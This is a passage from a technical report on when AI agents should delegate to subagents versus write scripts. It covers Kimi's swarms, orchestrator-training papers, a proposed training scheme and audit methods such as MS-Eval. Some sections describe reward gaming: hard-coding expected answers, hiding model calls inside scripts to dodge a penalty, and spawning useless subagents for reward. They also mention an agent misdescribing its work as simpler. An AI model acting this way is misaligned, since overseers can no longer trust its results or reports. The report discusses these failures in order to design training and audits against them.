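The Chinese company Moonshot AI has gone furthest in the other direction. Its *Kimi Introduces Agent Swarm* traces the approach to an employee who wanted a daily stock market briefing. She wrote a Python program that checked the news, looked up how many shares had risen by the daily maximum, and searched further under certain conditions. After a hundred lines she stopped, thinking, "I'm hand-coding a multi-agent system." Her team concluded that the model should decide for itself when to divide the work and who to give it to.

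Her program may have been the better choice for that job. It would run every day, and several of its conditions were exact, so a script that used a model only for the news would probably have been cheaper and easier to check. A swarm has a clearer advantage for a broad question that is expected to be asked only once.

Moonshot released its first swarm with the model Kimi K2.5 on January 27, 2026, and an expanded one with Kimi K2.6 on April 20, according to Moonshot AI's *K2.6 Agent Swarm*. The first could direct up to 100 subagents and 1,500 steps, and the second up to 300 subagents and about 4,000 steps. The company has since introduced the model K3 Swarm, and its *Agent Swarm* gives the same limits of 300 subagents and 4,000 steps. Nobody assigns the subagents' roles in advance.

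Moonshot used reinforcement learning, which rewards some choices more than others, to train its orchestrator to choose among actions that include starting a subagent. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) found no other company that had publicly disclosed training an orchestrator this way. It counts Claude Code as evidence that a harness offers subagents, but not as evidence that Anthropic trained its models to use them.

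Moonshot says that K2.6's swarm finishes tasks about 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. It also reports that in large searches, a single agent needs 3 to 4.5 times as many critical steps as a swarm. Critical steps are those on the longest chain that has to run in order, so they measure waiting time rather than total computation. If 300 subagents each take ten steps in parallel, they add about ten critical steps but 3,000 steps of computation.

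The speed-up is also small compared with the swarm's maximum size of 300 subagents. If 300 subagents finish a job only 4.5 times as fast as one, then by Amdahl's law, a standard formula for parallel computing, about 22% of the work must happen in sequence, or the subagents must lose an equivalent amount of time to waiting and repetition. Many tasks probably use far fewer than 300 subagents, so the swarm would be more efficient than this estimate suggests.

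*SwarmBench* (2026), a benchmark for orchestrators, measures how many subagents run at once separately from how much time they save. Kimi K2.5 kept the most subagents running, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, with slightly fewer, saved at least as much time. A model can start many subagents without being especially good at dividing the work so that none of them has to wait.

Moonshot compares its swarms with a single agent. A swarm would look excellent in that comparison for the invoices, because 300 subagents could read 2,000 files much sooner than one agent. But a script would probably finish the regular invoices before most of the subagents had started.

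### Will agents learn to work together?

In Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), Anson Ho and Jean-Stanislas Denain predicted systems like Moonshot's five months before the first swarm appeared. They argue that several agents can try different approaches to a hard problem and finish independent parts sooner. Separate agents also use memory better, because when one agent does five unrelated subtasks in a row, the computer still has to store its work on the first four while it does the fifth.

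In 2025, developers mostly assigned agents' roles by hand. Ho and Denain compare this with the early practice of telling models to "think step by step", which became unnecessary once training improved their reasoning. They expect training to also teach models how many agents to start, how to divide a task and what to do when two agents interfere with each other. Developers can't anticipate every situation, and the agent doing the work usually has better information.

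Ho and Denain recognise two obstacles to using teams of agents. Customers may prefer a cheaper answer to a slightly better one, and teams help much less when the parts of a task depend on a lot of shared information. They still believe that most economically important tasks can be divided, but they call the share an open question. They consider programming a prominent example of work valuable enough to justify the cost. Later experiments by Yuan, Lyu and their colleagues gave less encouraging results for programming.

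Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, had argued for the opposite approach in June 2025. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Walden Yan asked readers to imagine splitting the job of building the game Flappy Bird between two subagents. One builds a background that looks like Super Mario, the other builds a bird that doesn't match it, and the orchestrator has to combine the two. Every action involves unstated decisions, so agents that can't see each other's full traces will make decisions that conflict. Yan recommended using one agent with one continuous context, and having a model compress the history if it grew too long.

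That objection is strongest when the parts have to fit together, as they do in a game or a large program. It hardly applies to the list of board members, where a mistake about one company doesn't affect the others. Ho and Denain answer that trained agents can share what they know as they work. This would help with the mismatched bird, but the more the agents share, the less they save by having separate contexts.

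Moonshot has since trained a model to direct other agents, as Ho and Denain expected. They also expected handwritten rules to fade, which looks less accurate so far, because Claude Code and Codex both still had long instructions about delegation in October 2026, and Codex's forbade it unless someone asked. Sarkis agrees with them that better models no longer need elaborate fixed structures. Ho and Denain expected models to design their own teams instead, but the companies Sarkis describes often found that one agent was enough.

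Neither side gives much attention to scripts. Ho and Denain ask why anyone would answer emails one at a time if they could make a hundred copies of themselves. For many inboxes, a few filtering rules could handle the newsletters, receipts and automatic notices, and one agent could answer the rest.

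## How a preference for simple means could be trained

A developer can instruct an agent to consider writing a script before it delegates, or train the model to do so. Changing the instructions is much cheaper. In *AORCHESTRA*, Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a model read the traces, scores and costs of an orchestrator's past runs and rewrite the orchestrator's instructions. After several rounds, the orchestrator's accuracy on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, rose by 3 percentage points, and its average cost fell by 18.5%. In a separate experiment, they trained an orchestrator on examples of good delegation, which raised its score by 11.5 points.

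An agent can learn to choose a simple tool only if it can use one. Neither method could have taught a preference for scripts, because the orchestrator could only start a subagent or give a final answer.

### Learning from groups of runs

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and receives a score, called a reward. The training software then adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common version of this, has the model attempt the same task several times and compares each run with the others. If a run's reward is *R*, its advantage is:

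*A* = (*R* − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose four runs earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training makes the choices in the first two runs slightly more likely and those in the other two slightly less likely.

Every choice in a run gets the same advantage, so a pointless step in a successful run also becomes more likely. If all four runs earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

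### Rewarding cheaper helpers

In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) came closest to training the preference this report is about. They first tested whether instructions were enough. They gave two models 300 difficult exam questions and four helper models to call on, and asked for the best results at the lowest cost. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, passed the work to GPT-5 in 73% of cases. GPT-5 chose itself or its smaller version, GPT-5-mini, in 98%. Neither model's choices seem to have depended on what each question needed.

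They then trained Qwen3-8B to act as an orchestrator. It could search the web or a local collection of documents, run code, call task-specific functions, or send a question to another model. Most of these helper models just return an answer, so they are closer to single model calls than to subagents. A run earned a reward only if it solved the task. The size of the reward depended on the run's cost, how long it took and which tools it used, weighted by a user's stated preferences. One sample user kept confidential files on a company server and wanted to avoid sending data to outside services, so the weights favoured local search and models that could run on the server.

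Su and colleagues gave the model a random selection of tools in each training task and varied the prices to stop it from memorising a fixed set of helpers. The model therefore had to read the tools' descriptions and prices before choosing.

| Orchestrator | Helpers available | HLE | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cost | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Search, code and task functions | 35.1 | 74.0 | 77.7 | 30.2¢ | 19.8 |
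| GPT-5 | The same, plus other models | 21.2 | 57.5 | 62.3 | 17.8¢ | 13.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | The same, plus other models | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 27.6¢ | 18.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | The same, plus other models | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 9.2¢ | 8.2 |

HLE contains expert-level exam questions, FRAMES contains questions that need several Wikipedia articles to answer, and τ²-Bench contains customer service tasks. The cost and time are averages per task for HLE and FRAMES. Training cut the small model's costs by two thirds and improved all three scores. GPT-5 did much worse when it could call other models, because it kept calling GPT-5-mini. These models date from 2025 and are now far behind the best available, so the design of the reward matters more today than the scores.

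### A worked example of the reward

For each task, Su and colleagues measure the number of calls to each tool, the outcome, the cost and the time. They rescale each measure so that the best or largest value in the group of runs becomes 1 and the worst or smallest becomes 0. If every run has the same value for a measure, that measure counts as 0. They then multiply each rescaled measure by the user's weight for it and add up the results.

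Suppose two runs both solve a task. One makes four calls to the code interpreter and costs $0.02, while the other makes four calls to a large model and costs $0.30. The user assigns a weight of 1 to the interpreter, 0 to the large model, 1 to the outcome, 0.5 to the cost and 0 to the time.

| Measure | Weight | Run with code | Run with large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreter calls | 1 | 4, rescaled to 1 | 0, rescaled to 0 |
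| Large-model calls | 0 | 0, rescaled to 0 | 4, rescaled to 1 |
| Outcome | 1 | Correct, counts as 0 | Correct, counts as 0 |
| Cost | 0.5 | $0.02, rescaled to 1 | $0.30, rescaled to 0 |
| **Reward** | | **1.5** | **0** |

The mean and standard deviation are both 0.75, so the run with code has an advantage of +1 and the other run has −1. Both runs are correct, so the difference comes only from the user's preferences. Favouring the run with code looks much like what a least-agency rule requires.

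But the reward counts calls whether or not they were useful. Suppose one correct run makes a single interpreter call and costs $0.01, while another makes four and costs $0.02. The shorter run earns 0.5 for its lower cost, and the longer one earns 1 for its extra calls. Training would favour the longer run, even if three of its calls did nothing. A developer who wants fewer model decisions should therefore penalise those decisions rather than reward the agent for using a tool that usually replaces them.

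The same weights can also favour a method that often fails. Suppose the model attempts a task eight times, four times with code and four times with the large model. Two of the code runs are correct, and all four of the large-model runs are. Because some runs are now wrong, the outcome counts towards the reward again. Each correct code run earns 2.5, each wrong one earns 0, and each large-model run earns 1. The code runs average 1.25, which is more than 1, so training makes the model more likely to choose code even though code is right only half the time. Users of Su and colleagues' method could set other weights, but withholding the reward from wrong answers is not enough by itself to protect accuracy.

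The training halved the model's use of the code interpreter, from an average of 1.6 runs per task to 0.8. Calls to GPT-5 fell much further, from 6.0 to 1.6, while calls to GPT-5-mini and to local search rose. The model mainly learned to use cheaper helpers and fewer of them. This preference for low cost is valuable, but a cheap subagent would satisfy it as well as a script.

### The alternative the agent never tried

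Training can compare a script with a subagent only if the agent sometimes tries both. As Chenchen Zhang explains in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, if an agent starts a subagent and the job succeeds, the trace doesn't show whether the agent would have succeeded without it.

To find the value of delegating a job, someone has to know how a script would have done on the same job, starting from what the agent knew when it delegated. Comparing delegated jobs with other jobs can be misleading because the jobs may differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent always delegates free-text letters and always writes scripts for regular invoices, and gets 90% of the letters and 99% of the invoices right. Delegation would seem to cause mistakes, but the agent gets more letters wrong because they are harder.

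GRPO can help train a preference for simple means because all the runs in a group start from the same task. If some runs begin by delegating and others by writing a script, their rewards can be compared. But if an agent writes a script only 1% of the time, only about 8% of eight-run groups will include a run that does so. Su and colleagues also discard groups whose rewards hardly vary, so the agent learns nothing from a group in which every run makes the same choice with the same result.

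Later choices are harder to compare. By its tenth step, one run may have found the supplier's contract while another is still searching the wrong folder. If the first run then delegates and does better, either the contract or the subagent could be the reason. Zhang concludes that researchers can't work out the effect of starting a subagent from ordinary runs unless they make strong assumptions or the runs include both options from comparable positions. Among 84 papers and other sources up to May 2026, the survey found no method that gives an agent credit for deciding not to start a subagent.

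### Branching from a shared history

One solution is to return to an earlier point in a run and try something else. *E³-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) trains an orchestrator this way. The orchestrator sets an intermediate goal, plans the steps towards it, assigns each step to an agent and uses the results to set the next goal. During training, the software runs a task twice from start to finish. It then picks goals and plans from those runs at random, keeps everything before each one, and has the orchestrator decide again and continue to the end. With four new branches in each of two rounds, two initial runs can produce up to 16 more.

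Branches from the same point share a history, so differences in what happens next come from the new decision and from chance. Liu and colleagues compare each branch's token use with that of the other branches from its point and reward lower use. If two branches go on to use 2,000 and 6,000 tokens, the average is 4,000 and the standard deviation is 2,000, so the first branch receives +1 for being one standard deviation below the average, and the second receives −1 for being one above.

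The reward for success allows for chance, so a decision that succeeded in its only attempt earns 0.83, while one that succeeded in all four attempts earns 0.996. A simple average would give both a perfect score. Another reward depends on whether the plan is in a form that the software can carry out. Liu and colleagues standardise the three rewards separately and give success ten times the weight of cost. Cost can therefore decide between branches that succeed equally often, but it usually has little influence when one succeeds much more often.

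The orchestrator had the best score on all seven benchmarks, by 0.7 to 3.8 points, and was 1.16 to 1.59 times as token-efficient as the best competing method. The table shows how removing parts of the training affected the results. Scores are out of 100, with thousands of output tokens per task in brackets. Tokens from the more expensive agent count double.

| Training | Mathematics | Simulated housework and shopping | Research questions |
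|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 52.3 (6.2) | 66.5 (3.3) | 14.2 (10.4) |
| Separate runs instead of branches | 48.8 (7.8) | 62.3 (4.4) | 10.0 (11.8) |
| No reward for low cost | 50.6 (11.3) | 65.1 (5.7) | 13.5 (12.9) |

Without branching, scores fell by about four points and the orchestrator achieved only 62% to 74% as much per token. Removing the cost reward lowered scores less but raised token use by 24% to 82%. Branching didn't make training slow, because each branch reuses the first part of an earlier run. Training took 36 hours, compared with 41 for the strongest trained competitor.

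The token counts exclude the text the agents read and everything the orchestrator writes, so the real savings could be larger or smaller. In the setup Liu and colleagues published, the cheap and expensive agents run on the same small model and differ only in their context limits. The orchestrator learned to send more of the mathematics to the cheap agent and more of the household tasks to the expensive one, but this is a much narrower choice than one between a script and a subagent.

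E³-ORCH also never considers doing without an agent. One of its sample problems asks how many eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once are divisible by 22, and how far that count is from 2025. The orchestrator planned ten steps and assigned them all to agents, including the subtraction 2304 − 2025. The agents could run Python, but the orchestrator could not choose a program in place of an agent. Only 40,320 numbers use each of the eight digits once, so a short program could have checked them all and printed the answer, 279.

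Training can also assign credit to a particular decision without branching. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets a subagent pause and tell the orchestrator that its goal is unclear or that it lacks a tool. During training, a model judges whether an earlier decision by the orchestrator caused the problem. Vague instructions count against the orchestrator, but a user changing the task halfway through does not. This raised a small orchestrator's success rate by an average of 10% (relative) compared with other training methods. Here too, the orchestrator can create, revise and stop subagents but can't use a tool itself. Zhang mentions one exception, ParaManager, whose orchestrator chooses from a single list of tools and subagents.

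### Moonshot's reward for parallel work

Moonshot trained its first swarm to delegate more, not less. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the company's technical report on the model, calls the method Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning (PARL). It trains the orchestrator and keeps the subagents fixed, so that better results reflect better decisions by the orchestrator. The reward has three parts:

*r* = λ₁*r*(parallel) + λ₂*r*(finish) + *r*(performance)

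The performance part depends on how well the system did the task. The parallel part rewards the orchestrator for starting subagents. Moonshot added it to correct what it calls serial collapse, in which an orchestrator settles into doing everything itself. An untrained orchestrator probably divides work badly, so delegating earns it low rewards at first, and it may stop delegating before it learns to do it well.

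An orchestrator rewarded for starting subagents can collect the reward by starting many of them without dividing the task in any useful way, which Moonshot calls spurious parallelism. The finish part therefore rewards subtasks that subagents complete. Moonshot reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so that by the end the reward depends only on performance. It doesn't publish their starting values or the schedule.

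That doesn't make the finished model neutral between working alone and delegating. Moonshot built training tasks that a single agent would struggle to complete within its step limit, such as searches across many independent sources. It also capped each run's critical steps, which are the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest subagent in each parallel group. In the launch post on Kimi's website, Moonshot describes this cap as a bottleneck that makes sequential work impractical.

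A limit on critical steps can favour a swarm over a script. If 300 subagents shared the 2,000 invoices, each would read about seven and then report, so the job would take about nine critical steps. An agent that wrote a script in a dozen steps would use more critical steps, even though the swarm would take about 2,300 steps in total. With 100 subagents, the maximum for Kimi K2.5, each would read 20 invoices and the job would take about 22 critical steps, which is more than the script would need.

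On broad searches, the trained swarm scored 79.0% on a measure of complete and correct answers, compared with 72.8% for a single agent. PARL was therefore a reasonable answer to a real failure. The same failure could affect an agent that is bad at writing scripts early in training, and an agent trained to prefer scripts could end up in serial collapse.

### A proposed training scheme

None of these methods trains an agent to choose the least agentic means that does the job. The proposed scheme below combines parts of them, and nobody has tested it. It is meant to teach the rule's default form, in which an agent may delegate if it first records a reason that a person can check.

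Training tasks would come in pairs with the same wording, one favouring simple means and the other favouring delegation. For example, every total in one folder of invoices would follow a regular format, while many totals in the other would depend on deposits mentioned in earlier letters. An agent that had only learned to associate invoices with scripts would fail on the second folder, so the agent would have to look inside each folder before choosing.

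**Forced alternatives.** When the agent first chooses how to do a task, the training software would save a copy of the agent's files and context. It would then run the agent from that point several times with each option, removing the tool that starts subagents in some runs and requiring its use in others. One option should be a script that calls a model, since it might handle many letters that an ordinary script can't. The software would have to simulate payments and other outside effects.

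The software would measure each option's accuracy and count an option as adequate if its accuracy was within a set margin of the best option's and its total cost was reasonable. An option would lose points for being more agentic only if both it and a less agentic option were adequate.

Suppose the margin is half a percentage point and the penalty is one point. On the regular invoices, a script gets 99.0% right and subagents get 99.2%. Both are adequate, so the subagents take the penalty and score 98.2, while the script scores 99.0. On the letters with missing deposits, a script might get 20% right and subagents 95%. The script isn't adequate, so the subagents aren't penalised. Unlike the weights in the example from ToolOrchestra, this scoring could never favour a method that is right half the time over one that is always right.

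The cost condition keeps the agent from writing scripts that aren't worth their cost. At the earlier prices, a subagent can read three invoices for 15 cents, so writing a $4 script for them would be unreasonable. The margin should also depend on the cost of a mistake. Su and colleagues varied prices between tasks, and a trainer could likewise vary the cost of a mistake and tell the agent what it is. The agent could then learn to choose a subagent for a small advantage when an error costs $100 but not when it costs $1.

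Before the forced branches start, an agent that wants to delegate would write down what it expects a simpler option to get wrong. For example, it might predict that a script will miss the deposits in about sixty letters, and the script branch would show whether that was correct. The software would deduct points for false predictions and for reasons too vague to test. Subagents could also report when a subtask turned out to need no judgement, as in Feng and colleagues' system.

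The scheme's greatest practical difficulty is measuring small differences. If each option succeeds 90% of the time, eight pass-or-fail runs typically give an estimate that is off by about 11 percentage points. To compare two options that are about 99% accurate, the software would need around 4,000 invoices for each to reduce the typical error in the difference to 0.2 points. Having subagents read that many would cost $200. A wider margin would require far fewer invoices.

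GRPO makes inaccurate measurements more harmful. Because it divides by the standard deviation, a gap of less than a point produces the same advantages, +1 and −1, as a gap between total success and total failure. That is acceptable if both options are adequate, but if a bad script looks good by chance, training pushes the agent strongly in the wrong direction. The trainer should therefore pool results from many similar tasks before applying the penalty, and skip it when the comparison is unclear.

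### How the scheme could fail

An agent might learn to write scripts that pass the tests and break soon afterwards. A reward for scripts would also give the agent more reason to write the expected answer into the code, as Mane's cheap agents did. The trainer should grade every script on invoices that the agent has never seen, including some with new layouts, a different currency or a credit note.

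Training should also penalise a wrong total more than an invoice that the script sends to the exceptions list. If a correct total earns 1 point, an exception earns 0 and a wrong total loses 9, guessing scores better on average than an exception only when the script is right more than 90% of the time. This gives the agent a reason to write scripts that send doubtful invoices to the list. The penalty can't prepare a script for a change that nobody thought to include in the tests. Amazon's saved tools failed in this way when a data source switched from percentages to decimals.

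An agent could also evade the penalty more deliberately by hiding another agent inside a script. If the software counts only uses of the tool that starts subagents, it would miss a program that calls a model in a loop or launches a coding agent from the command line. Su and colleagues' count of interpreter calls would miss these programs too, because it records that the interpreter ran but not what the code did. All model calls in the training environment should therefore go through one server that records which program made them. The trainer could then classify a run by whether a model's answers determined the next action, whatever name the agent gave the program.

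As with the prohibition, the main agent could exploit another loophole by doing all the reading itself and then writing a program that prints the answers. Its own steps must therefore count towards the total too, or the training would only move the agentic work from the subagents to the main agent.

Training might also make an agent stop delegating even when delegation is the better choice. This could happen if the penalty is too large, if most of the training tasks suit scripts, or if the agent is so bad at instructing subagents early on that they nearly always fail. Moonshot addressed the last problem by temporarily rewarding the use of subagents. Forced branches would address it without a bonus, since the agent would keep practising delegation even when it preferred scripts. The training tasks should also include the kinds of delegation that earlier experiments support, such as long investigations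 by cheap models and searches that divide cleanly. If the agent started using subagents less on those tasks, the trainer would have to lower or remove the penalty.

The preference might not carry over to new work, though the existing results are moderately encouraging. When Su and colleagues changed the prices, their trained model's scores stayed almost the same. When they replaced the helper models with unfamiliar ones, its score on the exam questions fell from 37.1 to 22.0, but the untrained model's fell from 30.6 to 12.6, so training still helped. Liu and colleagues' orchestrator used a third agent sensibly without retraining. But none of these tests changed the type of choice the agent had to make. An agent that learned when to write scripts by working on invoices might still delegate the renaming of 5,000 photographs, or try to write fixed rules for judging complaints.

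A model trained in one harness may also behave differently in another because, as Zhang points out, the harness determines both what a model sees and what it can do. The preference might weaken if the training harness listed scripts and subagents side by side but the one used in deployment described only subagents in detail. Training should therefore vary the tool descriptions and the limits on subagents as well as the tasks.

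The preference could also generalise too broadly, which is the risk Askell and Carlsmith see in training on narrow behaviours. An agent penalised for delegating to subagents might become reluctant to ask a person for help, or start describing its work as simpler than it was. Neither change would show up in its accuracy on the training tasks, so an auditor would have to look for them separately.

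## How to audit an agent's choices

To judge whether an agent delegates sensibly, an auditor has to measure how often it delegates when a simpler method would do, how often it writes a script when it should delegate, and whether its stated reasons predict what it does. An accuracy score can't reveal poor delegation, because an agent that starts a subagent for every invoice may still get every total right.

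### Error rates and stated reasons

The needless delegation rate is the share of tasks the agent delegates, out of those a simpler method could handle adequately. The missed delegation rate is the share of tasks the agent attempts with a script or alone, out of those that need a subagent. An auditor needs both rates because an agent can, without exercising judgement, bring the first to zero by never delegating or the second to zero by always delegating.

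Each rate also needs its own denominator. If an audit covers 200 tasks, only 100 of them suited a script, and the agent needlessly delegated 30 of those, the rate of needless delegation is 30%, not 15%.

To check the agent's stated reasons, the auditor can ask for its rule about when to delegate, then have someone use that rule to predict its choices on 100 new tasks. If the agent delegates 40 of them, someone who always guessed "no delegation" would be right 60 times. A rule that gives 85 correct predictions describes the agent's behaviour fairly well, but if it gives only 62, people who read the agent's reasons in its traces are learning almost nothing about how it chooses.

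### The decision record

These measurements require a record of each choice. For the sixty letters with missing deposits, it might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Options available | Script, script with model calls, subagent |
| Option chosen | One subagent for all sixty letters |
| Reason | The deposits appear only in earlier letters, so a script would get about sixty totals wrong |
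| Permissions granted | Read files in the invoice folder |
| Cost | $4 expected, $6 spent |
| Result | 57 of 60 totals match the accountant's |

Before it acts, the agent should record the reason for its choice and how much time and compute it expects to use, since it can easily find a good reason for a choice that has already worked. It should also do this when it decides against delegating. If it records only the times it delegates, the auditor can find needless delegation but not cases where it should have delegated. A record for every tool call would be excessive, so the harness could require one only when the agent starts a subtask that it expects to take more than a few calls.

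Agent harnesses already record some of the information an audit needs. Claude's agent software logs each tool call and its result, and the message that ends a run includes the answer, the tokens used and the cost. But the total for a run doesn't show how much a single decision cost, and the log doesn't list the agent's alternatives.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* defines a more complete format. It represents a run as a graph with six types of event: orchestrator decisions, subagent starts, messages, tool calls, returned summaries, and steps that combine results. Each event's label gives the agent, its role and the content. Arrows labeled spawn, message, return or aggregate connect events that depend on one another. Chenchen Zhang has published a JSON version of the format, along with a sample trace and a program that checks whether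 a trace follows the format.

For the letters, an auditor could follow the arrows from the orchestrator's decision to the subagent's start, its returned summary and the finished spreadsheet. These show which option the orchestrator chose and what the subagent returned. The definition has no separate labels for the other options, the reason for the choice, the permissions, the cost or whether the answer was right. A developer could put these in an event's content, but software can't compare them across runs unless every harness records them the same way.

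Scripts fit the format less well than subagents do. Zhang gives a tool call authorised by an orchestrator's decision as one example of a dependency, but none of the four arrow labels describes that link. A script would appear as a tool call, without showing whether it was three lines long or contained a loop of model calls. An auditor would want to add a label for running code, a copy of the code, and a count of the model calls it made.

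### Mixed tasks

The simplest test gives the agent some tasks with a known adequate script and others that need judgement:

1. The auditor collects tasks with known answers and decides how accurate a result has to be.
2. For half of the tasks, the auditor writes a script and confirms on fresh cases that it meets the standard.
3. For the other half, the auditor confirms that a subagent meets the standard and that a programmer's best attempt at a script does not.
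4. The auditor gives both halves the same wording, mixes them and runs the agent.
5. The auditor classifies each run by what the agent actually ran, whatever it wrote in its reasons.

Suppose the agent delegates 30 of 200 tasks that have an adequate script. Its needless delegation rate is 15%, but another 200 tasks would probably give a slightly different figure. A standard formula for the 95% interval, with *p* as the observed rate, *n* as the number of tasks and *z* = 1.96, is:

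[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.15 and *n* = 200, this gives about 11% to 21%.

That range is so wide that an auditor could miss a real improvement. If a retrained agent delegates 20 of 200 different tasks, its rate is 10%, with an interval of 7% to 15%, and the difference could easily be luck. The auditor can learn more by giving both agents the same 200 tasks and looking only at those they handled differently. If the old agent alone delegated 14 tasks and the new one alone delegated 4, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 3% of the time if the agents were equally inclined to delegate.

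### Rerunning a decision

On real work, nobody has written a script in advance to show that a script would have been adequate. Ordinary traces don't show this either, because they record only the option the agent took. The auditor can instead restart the agent from the point where it chose and make it take the other option.

The auditor might choose 40 delegations at random from last month's traces. As in the proposed training scheme, the software reruns each job from the point where the agent delegated, five times with delegation disabled and five times with it required. A grader who doesn't know which runs used delegation scores the results. The auditor does the same for a sample of jobs on which the agent didn't delegate, to look for cases where it should have.

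Disabling delegation doesn't guarantee that the agent will write a script. It may instead read sixty letters one by one and run out of context, which would make a subagent look better than it is. A third set of runs should therefore require the agent to try a script first.

Five runs give little evidence about any one decision. Even if all 200 runs without subagents average 90% correct and all 200 with them average 92%, the true difference could still be about 6 points above or below the observed 2. The reruns are better for finding large mistakes, such as delegations that cost ten times as much and gained nothing. They need a copy of the outside world as it was when the agent made the decision.

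### Changing the circumstances

An agent that chooses for sound reasons should respond to changes that affect which option is best and ignore other changes. To test this, the auditor keeps the task the same and changes one other thing at a time.

At the earlier prices, processing a folder of 200 regular invoices would cost $10 with subagents and $4.20 with a script. If the price of a subagent falls to half a cent per invoice, subagents cost $1. An agent that weighs costs should then switch to subagents, or record that it is paying an extra $3.20 for totals that people can check more easily.

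If the files and the required output are the same, the agent shouldn't start subagents just because the request says "investigate these invoices thoroughly" instead of "total these invoices". It also shouldn't start them just because the tool for doing so has a grander name or is listed first.

If the auditor adds a fixed tool that reads the supplier's format correctly, the agent should use that tool instead of writing its own script. If the auditor takes away the agent's ability to run code, the agent can reasonably delegate more.

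The original and each altered version need several runs, because an agent's choices vary even between runs of the same version. A rise from 6 to 8 delegations in 20 runs is very weak evidence that the alteration had an effect.

The same method can test a reason the agent gives for its choice. If an agent says it delegated the letters because the deposits appear only in earlier correspondence, the auditor can add each deposit to the letter that mentions it and run the task again. If the agent still starts a subagent, and now explains that the letters are "varied in style", it was probably going to delegate anyway.

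### MS-Eval

Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MS-Eval*, measured needless and missed delegation directly. They took 166 tasks from a simulated workplace covering course management, a data warehouse, an online shop, the stock market, videos, railways, academic research and food. For each task they wrote an ideal plan that specified when to start subagents, which kinds to use and what each should do. The plans used subagents for 89 of the tasks and none for the other 77.

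The researchers first compared four arrangements using one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In the general arrangement, the model could start a planner, a read-only explorer, and a coder that could also make changes. The specialised arrangement replaced the explorer and the coder with six narrower subagents, such as a financial analyst and a report builder. The third arrangement forced the model to consult the planner first, and the fourth gave it the ideal plan.

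| Arrangement | Needless delegation | Missed delegation | Cost compared with working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| General subagents | 9.0% | 52.8% | 2.2 times |
| Specialised subagents | 57.1% | 16.8% | 2.0 times |
| Planner first | 61.0% | 15.7% | 2.4 times |
| Ideal plan supplied | 1.3% | 2.2% | 3.2 times |

The cost ratios follow from an index that Ding and colleagues report, and cover only tasks that the model delegated and completed.

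The model and tasks were the same in the first two rows, but needless delegation rose more than sixfold when the available subagents had specialist roles. Auditors change the circumstances to detect this kind of sensitivity. They also shouldn't expect a delegation rate measured in one harness to hold in another.

In the last row, the model followed the ideal plans. It succeeded about as often as it did alone and took 13% fewer critical steps, but cost more than three times as much. The plans were meant to run as much as possible in parallel and to keep exploratory reading out of the main agent's context. So "needed" here means that subagents could speed up the task, though a single agent could often have done it just as well for less money.

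Ding and colleagues then ran eight models with the specialised subagents and compared each with the same model working alone. The change in success rate is in percentage points over all 166 tasks.

| Model | Needless delegation | Missed delegation | Change in success | Cost ratio | MSQ index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 64.9% | 8.9% | +4.2 | 1.5 | 24.6% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 59.7% | 15.7% | +10.2 | 1.6 | 22.7% |
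| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57.1% | 16.8% | 0.0 | 2.0 | 20.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 16.8% | 50.5% | +10.2 | 0.96 | 17.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 50.6% | 26.9% | +1.2 | 2.1 | 16.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.5% | 7.8% | −21.7 | 2.6 | 15.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29.8% | 39.3% | −4.2 | 1.9 | 13.2% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 9.0% | 79.7% | +3.6 | 1.7 | 6.3% |

No model did well on both error rates. GPT-5.6 Sol delegated 72 of the 77 tasks that needed no subagents, while MiniMax-M3 worked alone on 71 of the 89 that supposedly needed them.

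The MSQ index multiplies a score for how closely a model's subagents matched those in the ideal plans by the average of its results for success, critical steps and cost, on a scale where 50% means no change from working alone. Kimi K3 was the only model to improve on all three results, but it ranks fourth on the index because it started few of the planned subagents. That penalty is wrong for someone who wants agents to use the least agentic means, and the separate columns are more informative.

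Ding and colleagues conclude that subagents help most open models and harm closed ones, but they tested only two closed models, which is weak evidence for a general rule. GPT-5.6 Sol also ran at its default medium reasoning effort, while three of the open models ran at their maximum. The study's 1,328 comparisons include only one per task for each model, so chance could explain the results for GLM-5.3, which gained 16 tasks with subagents and lost 9, and Claude Sonnet 5, which gained 15 and lost 22. Only the improvements for Kimi K3 (26 gained, 9 lost) and Qwen3.8-Max (20 gained, 3 lost) and the decline for GPT-5.6 Sol (9 gained, 45 lost) are clearly larger than chance would produce.

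The researchers attributed the difference in 559 of the comparisons to the main agent working without subagents. These include nearly half of the 625 cases in which having subagents available seemed to help. Some of that apparent benefit may come from the longer instructions that accompanied the subagents, and some from ordinary variation between runs.

Individual cases show more clearly what good and bad delegation looked like. One task required course enrolment data in a spreadsheet, a slide deck and an online sheet. GLM-5.3 had subagents read the courses and then make the three files, working in parallel at each stage, which took 23 critical steps instead of 36. GPT-5.6 Sol also started four subagents but ran them one after another, and took 63 steps instead of 25. On another task, its data analyst returned a summary that left out details, the subagents writing the files relied on it,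 and the task failed. The model had solved that task in 21 steps when working alone. Failures passed along like this accounted for 33 of the 45 tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol lost.

### What MS-Eval leaves out about scripts

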